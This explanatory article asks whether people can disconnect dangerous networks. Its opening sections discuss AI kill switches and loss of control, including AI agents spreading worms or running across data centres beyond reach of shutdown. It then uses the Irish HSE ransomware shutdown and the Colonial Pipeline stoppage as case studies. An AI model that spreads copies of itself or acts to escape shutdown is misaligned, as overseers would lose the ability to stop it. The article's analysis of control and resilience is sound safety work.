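# Pulling the plug: whether people can disconnect critical infrastructure from a dangerous network

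## What pulling the plug means and when it can work

"Pulling the plug" means stopping a dangerous computer system by switching it off or disconnecting it from everything else. Hospitals, pipelines, power grids and traffic signals depend on computer networks, and criminals, faulty software or an AI system acting against its operator's wishes can make these networks dangerous to the people they serve. The usual reassurance is that people can always turn the system off before the harm goes too far.

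Pulling the plug works only if someone notices the danger, there is something within reach to switch off, the person at the switch has the authority to use it, and everyone who relied on the system can manage without it for a while. These conditions may all be met in one place but not in another. Whether it works also depends on the source of the danger. A hospital getting through a month without its network after a criminal attack shows something about how hospitals cope, but very little about whether anyone could stop an AI model running in data centres on several continents.

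### Turing, Wiener and Kaczynski

The idea of controlling a thinking machine by turning it off is nearly as old as the computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing mentioned it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme that the Turing Archive dates to 15 May 1951. Most of the talk defends the view that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Near the end, Turing asked why so many people dislike that view. He said that a thinking machine might think better than its makers, and that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel humbled as a species. He mentioned turning off the power only in passing, and did not argue that it would work or explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment.

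*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), by the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Wiener's first objection was that a machine can work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, much as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react to seeing it.

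His second objection was that a control strong enough to stop the machine is useless to someone who doesn't know the machine needs stopping. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about his body's position. With a fast machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could have switched it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's evidence was modest (his best examples were programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play), but his argument doesn't depend on the machine being very intelligent and applies equally well to a computer worm.

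The best-known objection of another kind assumes that people know when to switch off and that the switch works. It comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* jointly published his manifesto under duress, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted a passage from it in a book. Most readers know the passage from Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy, who had a friend among the gravely injured, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but wrote that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage and felt he had to confront it. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, although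 Joy's main concern was technology that copies itself.

Kaczynski's argument starts from machines that do everything better than people. People let the machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Nobody hands power to the machines, and the machines do not seize it. The system grows more complicated until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then people cannot just turn the machines off, because they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide."

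Kaczynski's reasoning has gaps. He set out a second possibility, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines, and the claim about suicide does not apply to it. He also wrote of "the machines" as though people would have to switch them all off together, but a real disconnection usually affects one network or one company. And he treated dependence as total, although people can lose a tenth of a service or all of it, within minutes or over weeks, and can reduce the loss by keeping older methods in working order. The mechanism he described still holds despite these objections, because a series of sensible decisions to delegate can leave people unable to switch machines off without doing themselves too much harm.

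That weaker claim does not require machines that are better at everything, and computer scientists make it about present-day AI. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an agency report from September 2026, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto said that cutting off AI systems' computing power will become harder as institutions build AI into their daily work, because legitimate functions would stop along with the dangerous one. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University said in the same report that talk of a kill switch can encourage the misleading idea that AI is developing a will of its own, and that growing dependence is the more concrete risk.

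### Shutdown and isolation

A *cut* is any deliberate act that stops a network or separates something from it. A *shutdown* is a cut that switches off the network, system or model. *Isolation* is a cut that disconnects a system from other networks but leaves it running.

Suppose a hospital finds malicious software on its computers. Turning off the servers stops the software but also cuts off access to patient records. If the staff instead unplug the hospital's internet line, the attackers lose their remote connection and doctors can still open records over the internal network, but any malicious program already inside keeps running. Isolation can also disable systems that people expected to keep working. For example, a records system that checks each login with an outside company may lock everyone out when the internet connection is cut.

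A developer can also shut down an AI model by cutting the power to the servers running it, or isolate it by removing only its internet access, which lets it go on computing. The difference matters most for an *AI agent*, an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. Papernot told the agency that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs. If the agent has spread a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), the defenders would have to interrupt every copy at once, device by device.

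A *kill switch* is a prepared means of stopping a system quickly, whoever may use it. It need not be a button. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. The machines would then stop if people did nothing, which deals with part of Wiener's worry about slow reactions. But a failure in the signalling system would also stop machines that nobody wanted to stop.

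*Loss of control* means that an AI system is doing something its developer or operator did not intend, and they are unable to direct it. Both conditions must hold, so if an agent does something unwanted but halts on command, its operator has not lost control of it. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation's files and demand payment, does not count because people are directing it.

### Office computers, physical equipment and what carries on without them

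Infrastructure companies run two kinds of computer system. *Information technology* (IT) covers business systems such as email, billing and records. *Operational technology* (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. A water company that loses its IT may be unable to send bills, but if it loses its OT, staff may have to drive out and turn valves by hand, and customers may go without water if there are too few staff. Operators can isolate IT from OT so that an intruder in the email system has no route to the pumps.

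Some equipment has a *fail-safe state*, the condition a device enters by design when it loses control or power. For example, a traffic signal may flash red. This state protects people from the device itself but doesn't guarantee that the service continues, so drivers at a flashing signal have to work out for themselves when to cross the junction.

*Dependence* is how much of a service people lose, and how fast, when the network is gone. The speed matters as much as the amount. A company with two weeks of stock in its warehouse can keep supplying customers for about two weeks after losing its ordering system. *Fallback* is whatever keeps the service running during a cut, such as paper records, hand-operated equipment or a backup system. A backup that needs the same network or login server as the main system will fail along with it.

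### Could and would

Whether people could make a cut depends on equipment, access and knowledge of where the dangerous system is running, but whether they would make it depends on authority, incentives and nerve. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, and public discussion often confuses the two. For example, *AI kill switch* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways of pulling the plug on their systems, but that lawmakers may need to make such safeguards mandatory. His first point is about whether laboratories could shut their systems down, and his second suggests that he did not want to leave it to the companies to decide whether they would.

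Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Hall that building a cut-off for a local system is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Doing the same on a global scale, he said, would be almost impossible. Even for a local system, he thought the incentives were "just not aligned" with using the switch, because a shutdown harms operations and competitiveness. Nitzberg said the people involved might have to decide before they had all the information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thought companies have to settle their response in advance, and that a kill switch system has no chance of working without the right policies.

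These are expert opinions given to a journalist, not measurements. For a system on known servers, Vermeer doubted whether people would shut it down, since they may have good reasons to leave it running. The opinions differ from the popular picture, in which the main difficulty is that the machine resists being shut down.

### Conditions for a cut that works

In the most systematic treatment of the question, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how AI might contribute to catastrophe and which barriers would have to fail along the way. They consider shutdown practical and effective for a model running on known infrastructure. They call the belief that it will work generally the "shutdown assumption", and that belief rests on three conditions: people identify the dangerous activity in time, the activity sits in components they can reach, and they can interrupt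 it without creating a greater hazard. The paper is conceptual and contains no incident data, so these conditions come from reasoning about complex systems and still need checking against events.

The condition about time comes from Wiener, with some additions. Tests may miss behaviour that appears only after deployment, and automated decisions may be too fast and too numerous for anyone to inspect. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an ideal sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and then intervene, but they note that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anybody understands the cause. A late disconnection may still be worthwhile because it can prevent further damage, though it cannot take back outputs that other people or machines have already acted on.

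Switching off one component may not stop the process it belongs to. If other copies of a program are running, or other systems have already taken up its results, the rest continues without the original. Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales, cited by NDTV, sorted AI systems into three levels on similar grounds. Emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice for a centralised system wholly under its operator's control. It is much harder at the other two levels, where AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines. An AI system spread across many data centres, the situation that prompted RAND's study of a global internet shutdown, is an extreme case. However, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a distributed system can be kept stoppable through boundaries prepared in advance between its parts and shutdown procedures agreed by its various owners.

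Kaczynski's objection concerns the remaining condition, that the cut must not create a greater hazard. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to the switch but still be unable to act because it has no workable alternative to the system. Independent fallbacks, staff who remember how to do the work without the system, and rehearsed changeover procedures all reduce the harm a cut would cause.

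The two authors go on to write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors: the ability to locate the dangerous process, the visibility of its behaviour, effective authority, the ability to isolate or interrupt its parts, the dependence of important services on it, and independent fallback capacity. They leave the function itself unspecified and assign no numbers, so the list is a guide to what to look for. Five questions cover the same ground in a form that anyone can put to a particular case:

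1. Did people notice the danger in time?
2. Could a cut reach it?
3. Who had the authority to order the cut?
4. What was the fallback?
5. What did the cut and the restart cost?

The last question includes the restart because reconnecting a network can take longer than disconnecting it, so counting only the time offline would underestimate the disruption. Technicians may have to check every machine for whatever caused the trouble, restore files and type in the records that staff kept on paper.

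### A rule for deciding

A simple expected-cost rule helps decide whether a cut is worth making, which the five questions do not settle. Let *p* be the chance of harm if the network stays connected, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *q* the chance that the cut works, and *C* the cost of the cut and the restart.

Leaving the network connected has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Cutting it costs *C* for certain, and the harm may still come if the cut fails, which adds *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. The cut is the cheaper choice when *C* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* is less than *pL*. After cancelling, the rule is to cut when

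*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *q* × *L* gives a threshold. The cut is worth making once *p* rises above *C* / (*q* × *L*).

Suppose an operator expects to need a six-day cut (all numbers here are invented). Stocks and overtime hold the damage to $20 million a day for the first three days, after which it rises to $60 million a day. The restart costs another $60 million, so the total cost, *C*, is $300 million (60 + 180 + 60). The harm would cost $3 billion. If the cut is certain to work, the operator should make it as soon as the chance of harm passes 10%.

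Suppose the operator has a fallback that removes two-thirds of the daily cost. The six days then cost $80 million instead of $240 million, *C* falls to $140 million, and the threshold drops to about 4.7%. Without the fallback, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20% if the cut has only an even chance of working, perhaps because nobody knows whether the intruder has a second way in.

| Invented case | *C* | *q* | Cut when *p* exceeds |
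|---|---|---|---|
| Six-day cut, no fallback | $300m | 1 | 10% |
| Six-day cut with fallback | $140m | 1 | about 4.7% |
| Six-day cut, no fallback, may fail | $300m | 0.5 | 20% |
| Six-day cut with fallback, may fail | $140m | 0.5 | about 9.3% |
| Three-day cut, no fallback | $120m | 1 | 4% |

A good fallback therefore reduces the harm from a cut and also lets the operator act early, when the evidence is usually weak. Noticing the danger late raises the threshold for a cut, because *L* should include only the loss that a cut can still prevent. If $2 billion of the $3 billion has already been lost by the time anyone notices, the threshold for the original six-day cut rises from 10% to 30%.

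In these terms, Kaczynski's claim is that *C* has grown larger than *q* × *L*, so that no value of *p*, not even certainty, would justify the cut. In the example, this happens if the cut has to last more than 51 days without a fallback, well short of the three months of isolation in the CI Fortify plan for infrastructure operators. With a fallback that removes two-thirds of the daily cost, the limit rises to about five months. Whether switching off would be ruinous therefore depends partly on what people prepared beforehand.

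The rule leaves out a good deal, including deaths. *L* and *C* are sums of money, but at a hospital, both disconnecting and leaving an attacker inside can put patients at risk. Anyone using the rule there must either put a monetary value on lives or count the lives at risk under each choice separately from the money.

The rule also treats *p* as a known number. In the first hours of an incident, one engineer may put the chance of serious harm at 2% and another at 30%. With a threshold of 10%, they would reach opposite decisions. Waiting for better information is often sensible, but it can allow more harm if the danger is spreading, and a single comparison of *p* × *q* × *L* with *C* does not account for that. An operator can at least work out the threshold before any emergency, when there is time to argue about *C*, and then only has to judge whether *p* seems to be above or below it.

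The threshold also depends on whose costs and losses are counted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company would bear $250 million of the $300 million cost of the cut but only $500 million of the $3 billion loss, with the rest falling on its customers and neighbours. The threshold is 10% when everyone's money is counted but 50% when only the company's is, so a manager who follows the rule on the company's behalf will leave a dangerous network running even at a one-in-three chance of the loss. A government may make the opposite error and order a cut too readily when businesses and households pay for it.

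## Hospitals that switched off their networks

On 14 May 2021, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) switched off all its computer systems and disconnected its national network from the internet. The HSE provides the country's public health services through 54 acute hospitals and thousands of smaller sites, with more than 70,000 computers and other devices. Criminals, who directed the attack by hand, had broken into the network eight weeks earlier. At about one o'clock on the morning of the shutdown, they started encrypting its files with ransomware called Conti.

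The most detailed account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned. The reviewers interviewed more than 190 people and studied over 2,500 documents and records. They sampled only nine of the hospitals, which they identify by letter, and did not independently verify everything the HSE gave them.

### Eight weeks of missed warnings

On 18 March, an HSE employee opened an Excel file attached to a phishing email and infected a single computer. The computer's antivirus signatures, the descriptions used to recognise malicious software, had not been updated for more than a year. On 31 March the antivirus program still detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but it was set only to monitor, so it recorded them without blocking them.

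The intruders did little more until 7 May, when they reached the HSE's servers. Over the next five days they got into seven hospitals. The HSE had put few barriers inside its network so that staff anywhere could easily reach the programs they needed. This also meant that someone who broke in at one site could move on to the others.

Two hospitals noticed warning signs before the HSE did. On 10 May, Hospital C asked its security supplier whether it should worry about an alert, and the supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus program had dealt with the threat. On 12 May, Hospital A warned the HSE that suspicious activity seemed to be coming from the HSE's own servers. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) names the hospital that raised this alarm as Beaumont, in Dublin. HSE staff investigated the next day and wrongly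 concluded that the threat came from the hospital. That same day, the HSE's antivirus supplier warned that nobody had dealt with threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May. In response, the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

Unlike the operators Wiener worried about, who get no feedback from a fast machine, the HSE received plenty of alerts over several weeks. But according to PwC, it lacked people with the expertise to understand them. It had the equivalent of about 15 full-time cybersecurity staff, two of them students, in a service that employed 130,000 people.

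Beaumont hired outside specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health, which received a separate warning on 13 May, installed monitoring software that blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. PwC judged that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption, so on 12 and 13 May the HSE could probably have avoided the worst of the damage without switching off the whole health service.

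### The order to disconnect

The HSE acted quickly once the encryption started.

| Time on 14 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | The attackers run the ransomware at the HSE and six hospitals |
| 02:50 | Hospitals begin reporting that systems are unavailable |
| 04:36 | Staff find encrypted servers in the HSE's data centre |
| 05:10 | Network specialists hold their first call and decide to cut all connections inside and outside the national network |
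| About 06:00 | The chief executive tells the board |
| 08:30 | The national crisis management team meets |
| By 10:00 | The HSE has started switching off all its systems |

The HSE both disconnected its network and switched off its servers. The specialists on the 05:10 call decided to disconnect, a little over two hours after the first report from a hospital. Later that morning the chief operating officer and the chief information officer decided to shut down the servers. Nobody seems to have lost time waiting for permission, and the board heard about the incident only after the decision to disconnect.

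The benefit of the shutdown is harder to measure. It removed the attackers' access to the network, but HSE managers later told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the HSE's computing environment. If that figure is right, the shutdown itself deprived the HSE of at most the other 20%, and many of those machines would have been of little use without the encrypted servers. PwC found no evidence that the attackers had directly compromised medical devices. It attributed the limited damage to the relative simplicity of the attack, which used ransomware that did not spread by itself, and did not credit the shutdown.

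The HSE's authority to give the order was also not entirely clear. PwC found no document that gave it the power to disconnect everyone. Many Irish hospitals are "voluntary" hospitals, which receive state money and use the national systems but are, as the Comptroller and Auditor General notes, separate legal entities. Some hospital staff complained that the HSE had ignored how heavily their services relied on the national systems and what a sudden disconnection might do to patients.

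The HSE's central IT office told every site to power down and wait, and had no procedure for exceptions. Hospital B hired an outside firm, which reported that the ransomware had not affected the hospital's systems, and urgent radiotherapy resumed there within the first week. PwC's timeline lists Hospital B among the places where the attackers ran the ransomware, so the firm may have been describing only part of the hospital's network. The blanket order had apparently kept usable equipment out of action, but a hospital that reconnects on its own judgement could let an intruder back into a shared network.

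English hospitals had faced a similar choice in May 2017, when a ransomware worm called WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted about 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services in England. More than half of the disrupted trusts had no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and national officials then had to reach them by telephone and WhatsApp. Companies also shut down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did when it stopped pumping fuel a week before the HSE's shutdown.

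### Running a health service by text message

The cut also disabled the HSE's email and networked telephones. Staff switched to mobile phones, old analogue lines, fax machines and in-person meetings. The HSE had no central list of employees' contact details. At two in the afternoon it texted the work phones it had issued, but the message did not reach employees without one. Some employees first learned of the attack from the news.

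Over the following days people improvised with WhatsApp groups, and the HSE gave its senior managers new mailboxes. Within a week it allowed staff to use their personal email accounts. It restored national email on 28 May, initially for 34,000 users.

The HSE could still use its public website because, after previous IT failures, it had made the site less dependent on its own network. The communications team could post updates there and tell staff by phone to look for them. Patients received inconsistent instructions. Some hospitals told them to come in unless they heard otherwise, and others told them to stay at home unless the hospital called.

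### What medical equipment loses

A hospital network mostly carries patients' identities, doctors' orders and results from machines. Many machines can do their physical work without the network, but that work may be of little use without this information.

In a hospital with a full set of electronic systems, a blood test shows how this works:

1. The doctor orders the test on a computer, and the system attaches the patient's identity to the order.
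2. The laboratory system tells the analyser which tests to run on which tube.
3. The analyser measures the sample.
4. The result travels back to the patient's record, where the doctor reads it.

Without the network, the analyser can still do the third step, but people have to do the rest. In Ireland, staff wrote the orders by hand, carried them to the laboratory and typed them in, and returned the results in much the same way. This was slower, and staff could make a mistake each time they copied something.

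Bedside equipment is less affected. Many ventilators have their own controls, sensors and alarms, and keep delivering breaths at the settings staff have chosen. Many infusion pumps also keep delivering drugs at the set rate. However, SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, points out that nurses can no longer monitor patients remotely and may miss a critical change. The ward then needs more staff to go from bed to bed, when paperwork is already taking up more of their day.

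Radiotherapy, by contrast, stopped at all five HSE centres, according to PwC. The treatment machine needs a plan, made for each patient in advance, that sets the dose and direction of every beam. Hospitals could not open the plans of some cancer patients who were halfway through treatment, and could not safely continue without taking new images. Some took these images on scanners at nearby private hospitals.

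| Equipment or system | What it can often do alone | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Deliver breaths and sound alarms at the bedside | Remote monitoring and automatic records |
| Infusion pump | Deliver the drug at the set rate | Electronic orders and automatic records |
| X-ray machine or scanner | Take an image and show it on its own screen | Earlier images, and delivery to doctors elsewhere |
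| Laboratory analyser | Measure a sample | Electronic orders, patient details and results |
| Radiotherapy machine | Very little without the treatment plan | The plan and the images behind it |
| Electronic prescribing | Nothing | Current drugs, doses and allergy warnings |

On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, including outpatient clinics, scans, some pathology tests and planned surgery. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected. Community clinics lost their appointment lists, patient histories and records of whether instruments had been sterilised. The online system for COVID-19 vaccinations was down for only a few hours.

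The disruption also affected people who were not ill. Staff without email could not process birth registrations normally, and some parents waited longer for child benefit payments or passports.

### Working on paper

Hospitals call their fallback for computer failures *downtime procedures*. In a typical procedure, staff write notes and drug charts on paper forms, give new patients temporary record numbers, track beds on a whiteboard, and send runners with samples and results. Once the computers work again, staff type in the paper records.

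These procedures kept Irish hospitals open. Some hospitals had prepared and rehearsed them for particular tasks, and others invented them on the day. But planners had designed most of them for a short failure of one system. Four maternity hospitals had a plan for losing their electronic records during a software upgrade or a data-centre fault, but they had to work without their patients' histories for much longer than planned. The HSE's emergency exercises had covered storms, epidemics and terrorism, always on the assumption that the computers would keep working. No plan covered the loss of every system for weeks, let alone the three months of isolation envisaged in the CI Fortify plan.

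Some continuity plans were inaccessible because there were no printed copies, and the IT teams had no offline copies of their network diagrams.

Some staff had also never worked in a hospital that used paper, and risked overlooking information because the forms set it out differently. Identifying patients became difficult. One hospital could not look up its appointments and did not know what to do with people who arrived without their letter. In another case, a surgeon rang a family doctor to ask where a patient due for surgery was, but the patient had already had the operation.

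Doctors had to make decisions without scans, test results or patient histories. A week into the shutdown, the State Claims Agency, which handles negligence claims against Irish public hospitals, confirmed that the state would cover clinicians for decisions made under these conditions. Many staff had just worked through four waves of COVID-19. After five days, the HSE's managers had identified burnout among the response team as a risk and introduced rotas.

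PwC thought the parts of the health service that still relied on paper records were arguably the best equipped to carry on. Community services, for instance, used little IT beyond email, and their staff were used to paper charts. This fits Kaczynski's point about dependence. PwC still recommended continuing with digital records, while building more resilience and rehearsing for a long outage. Without those preparations, a hospital that digitises its records may lose its paper fallback.

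### Four months to restore

The HSE needed a few hours to switch everything off and more than four months to bring almost everything back.

| Time after the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital programs restored | Community programs restored | Business programs restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

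By 21 September, 1,075 of the HSE's 1,087 programs were working again. The ransomware caused most of this four-month delay, since technicians would have had to decrypt and clean the servers even if nobody had ordered a shutdown.

The Irish government had refused to pay a ransom, but on 20 May the attackers posted a link to the decryption key. The HSE's contractor tested the key and used it to build a more stable decryption tool. The HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC considered it highly likely that without the key the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data and taken considerably longer to recover. A hospital whose attackers keep the key could therefore take longer to recover than the HSE did.

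Missing information slowed the recovery too. The HSE had no complete list of its programs, their owners or the order in which to restore them, and staff had to compile one during the crisis. They began with seven programs from a list of essential services they had drawn up for regulatory purposes. The HSE did not formally adopt patient care as the basis for its restoration order until day 11. Some programs the technicians had marked as restored still did not work, because they depended on others that were down. For more than two weeks, staff could not get into the main patient administration system because of delays in restoring the login directory.

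Every system then had to meet security requirements before it could rejoin the network, so machines stayed disconnected even after they were repaired. In December 2021 hospitals were still reconciling the paper records with the electronic ones. Some of the paper records were duplicate, incomplete or wrong.

### Evidence on deaths

PwC could not say how many patients the incident had harmed. The paper backlog had left gaps in the data, and COVID-19 and staff shortages were disrupting care at the same time. Ireland published no waiting-list figures for June 2021.

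The best evidence comes from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) assembled a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals and linked it to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Comparing attacked hospitals with hospitals that were never attacked could mislead, because criminals may choose their victims for reasons that also affect death rates. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, and measured changes from the week before the attack (see their appendix). This method works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the attack.

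Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes findings that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. It also quotes a 34–38% rise in hospital deaths among patients who had already been admitted when an attack began. The focus on these patients matters because an attacked hospital often sends ambulances elsewhere, which changes the mix of new arrivals but not the mix of patients already there.

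According to SecureWorld, about three in every 100 Medicare inpatients normally die, and about four in 100 die during an attack. A hospital with 200 Medicare inpatients when an attack begins could therefore expect about two additional deaths.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Neprash put the increase at 20–35% in an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2023), before the study had passed peer review. An earlier manuscript by McGlave and colleagues estimated that patient numbers fell by 17–25%, and this estimate hardly changed in the later version. The results cover only Medicare patients, and younger and healthier people may be affected less.

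The more serious limitation is that the study measures an attack and a disconnection together. Some hospitals lose their systems because criminals encrypt them, some because their own staff switch them off, and many, like the HSE's, for both reasons. The data cannot show how many of the deaths a deliberate cut alone would have caused. Much of the harm probably comes from losing records, test results and remote monitoring, which a deliberate cut would also make unavailable. But a hospital that disconnects itself in an orderly way, with its files intact, should be able to reconnect much sooner. The figure of one additional death per 100 inpatients is therefore a warning that a cut could kill patients, but it is probably too high as an estimate for a short, well-prepared one.

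In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how researchers at the University of California San Diego scanned hospitals' internet-connected services before, during and after the failure. They detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, or about a third, according to Digital Health Insights. Of the 1,098 outages they counted, 21.8% affected services used directly in patient care. *EPtalk by Dr. Jayne 7/24/25* (Dr. Jayne, 2025) lists imaging, patient monitoring, laboratory and pharmacy systems among these services. This Week Health's *UCSD Study* gives the median downtime as about five hours, with some outages lasting more than 48 hours.

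That study counted services, not patients, so it does not provide a death rate to compare with the Medicare figure. A scan from outside also misses computers that do not face the internet. The failure was also unplanned, whereas a hospital that disconnected deliberately might be able to prepare paper forms first.

The fallback in 2024 looked much like the Irish one three years earlier, even at a large and wealthy hospital group. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. The system cancelled all non-urgent visits that day but kept emergency care open, TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments* reported.

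Individual deaths have rarely been linked to such incidents. In June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that one of its patients had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was among several contributing factors. That is a weaker claim than saying the delay caused the death. The incident also shows that a hospital can keep its own network running and still lose a service its doctors need within hours, because the failure was at a supplier.

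## Colonial Pipeline's decision to stop pumping

On Friday 7 May 2021, a week before the HSE's shutdown, the American company Colonial Pipeline stopped all 5,500 miles of its fuel pipelines. It did so about 70 minutes after an employee found a ransom note. The pipelines carry petrol, diesel, jet fuel and heating oil from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. They normally move about 100 million gallons a day and supply roughly 45% of the East Coast's fuel. Fortune (2021) reported that the FBI linked the ransomware to DarkSide, a Russian-speaking criminal group. As in Ireland, the attackers were people, not an AI system.

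The ransomware had encrypted Colonial's business computer systems, but investigators found no evidence that the attackers reached the operational technology that controls the pipeline. Even so, most of the pipeline's fuel stopped moving for more than five days.

### From the ransom note to a full stop

The attackers got in at least eight days before anyone at Colonial noticed. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, they logged in on 29 April with an employee's username and password through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach company systems from outside. Colonial had not intended that VPN profile to be in use, and its security tests had missed it. The profile required only a password.

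Staff discovered the attack because the criminals left a ransom note. An intruder who wanted to damage the pipeline would have had no reason to leave one.

Colonial's chief executive gave a House committee the most detailed timeline (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). He said that an employee found the ransom note on an IT system just before 5 a.m. and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered all work to stop. Employees began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that every line had stopped. The physical shutdown therefore took about 15 minutes, and most of the preceding 55 minutes were presumably spent passing on the news and deciding what to do.

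A letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021) repeated press reports that the employee found the note on a control-room computer at 5:30. A note in the control room would suggest that the ransomware had come closer to the OT. Blount's version is more precise and comes from inside the company, although he had an interest in defending its response. In both versions, Colonial stopped the pipeline within about 75 minutes.

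The supervisor did not need the chief executive's permission. Everyone at Colonial, from Blount to the workers in the field, had *stop-work authority*, the right to halt operations if they believed safety was at risk. In one answer to senators, Blount described the shutdown as both his and his employees' decision, but he wrote in his timeline that the supervisor gave the order.

This authority is the main reason Colonial acted so fast, but it came from a safety culture built around more ordinary hazards. Blount said the company had trained its staff to respond to any threat, even an extension cord that someone might trip over. Shutting down a system that serves more than 50 million people is far more disruptive than stopping work over a loose cord, and the supervisor was in a much better position to judge the danger to the pipeline than the effect on petrol stations in 13 states. The company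 had never shut down the whole system before, except for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium as a precaution against the Y2K bug.

### Why an attack on IT stopped the fuel

Blount said that Colonial's staff did not know where the attack had started or how much of the network it affected, so stopping everything was the surest way to contain it. They feared that the malicious software would spread from the IT systems to the OT systems, or had already done so. An intruder in the OT systems might have been able to operate a pipeline full of fuel.

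Blount said that "even a one percent chance" of such an intrusion was enough reason to shut the pipeline down (Stars and Stripes, 2021). He stated this as a principle and did not claim to have calculated the probability.

If the staff had trusted the barrier between the two networks, they could have isolated the OT and continued pumping. They would have lost many business systems but kept control of the pipeline. But the barrier was useful only if they could tell, within an hour or so, that it had held. Blount later said the company probably did not know for days whether the attackers had entered the OT.

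### Billing and scheduling

Some reports said instead that Colonial halted operations because the attack had compromised its billing system. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes a CNN report in which three people briefed on the matter gave this explanation and said the company worried that it would not know how much to charge customers for the fuel they received.

The journalist Kim Zetter had raised the issue a few days earlier. Her sources said that losing the automated ticketing system Colonial used to bill customers could delay the restart, The Stack reported. After CNN's report, Zetter wrote that it had confirmed her account of why the company shut down, according to Mediaite's *Colonial Pipeline Shut Down Distribution Because It Couldn’t Bill Customers*. But a billing failure can delay a restart without having caused the shutdown.

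Colonial gave safety as its main reason for the shutdown. Hulsey (2021) reported that, according to Blount, the company stopped the pipeline to keep DarkSide from controlling it, and the shutdown was "not simply" due to an inability to bill. That wording allows for billing as a secondary reason. Blount testified to the Senate under oath, but critics and plaintiffs were already accusing his company of negligence. CNN's sources were anonymous.

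The timing supports Colonial's account of the first hour. A control-room supervisor who had just learned of a ransom note was probably not thinking about billing, and nobody yet knew which systems the company had lost. Billing more plausibly explains why the pipeline stayed closed. Colonial carries other companies' fuel from 29 refineries to about 260 delivery points, so it needs to know whose fuel is in the line and where it should come out.

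*Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a transcript published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, supports this view. Blount told the senators that his staff spent the first week restoring the "critical" IT systems they needed to restart safely. They considered running the whole pipeline by hand but decided repairing those systems would be quicker. He did not list the systems or say whether billing was among them.

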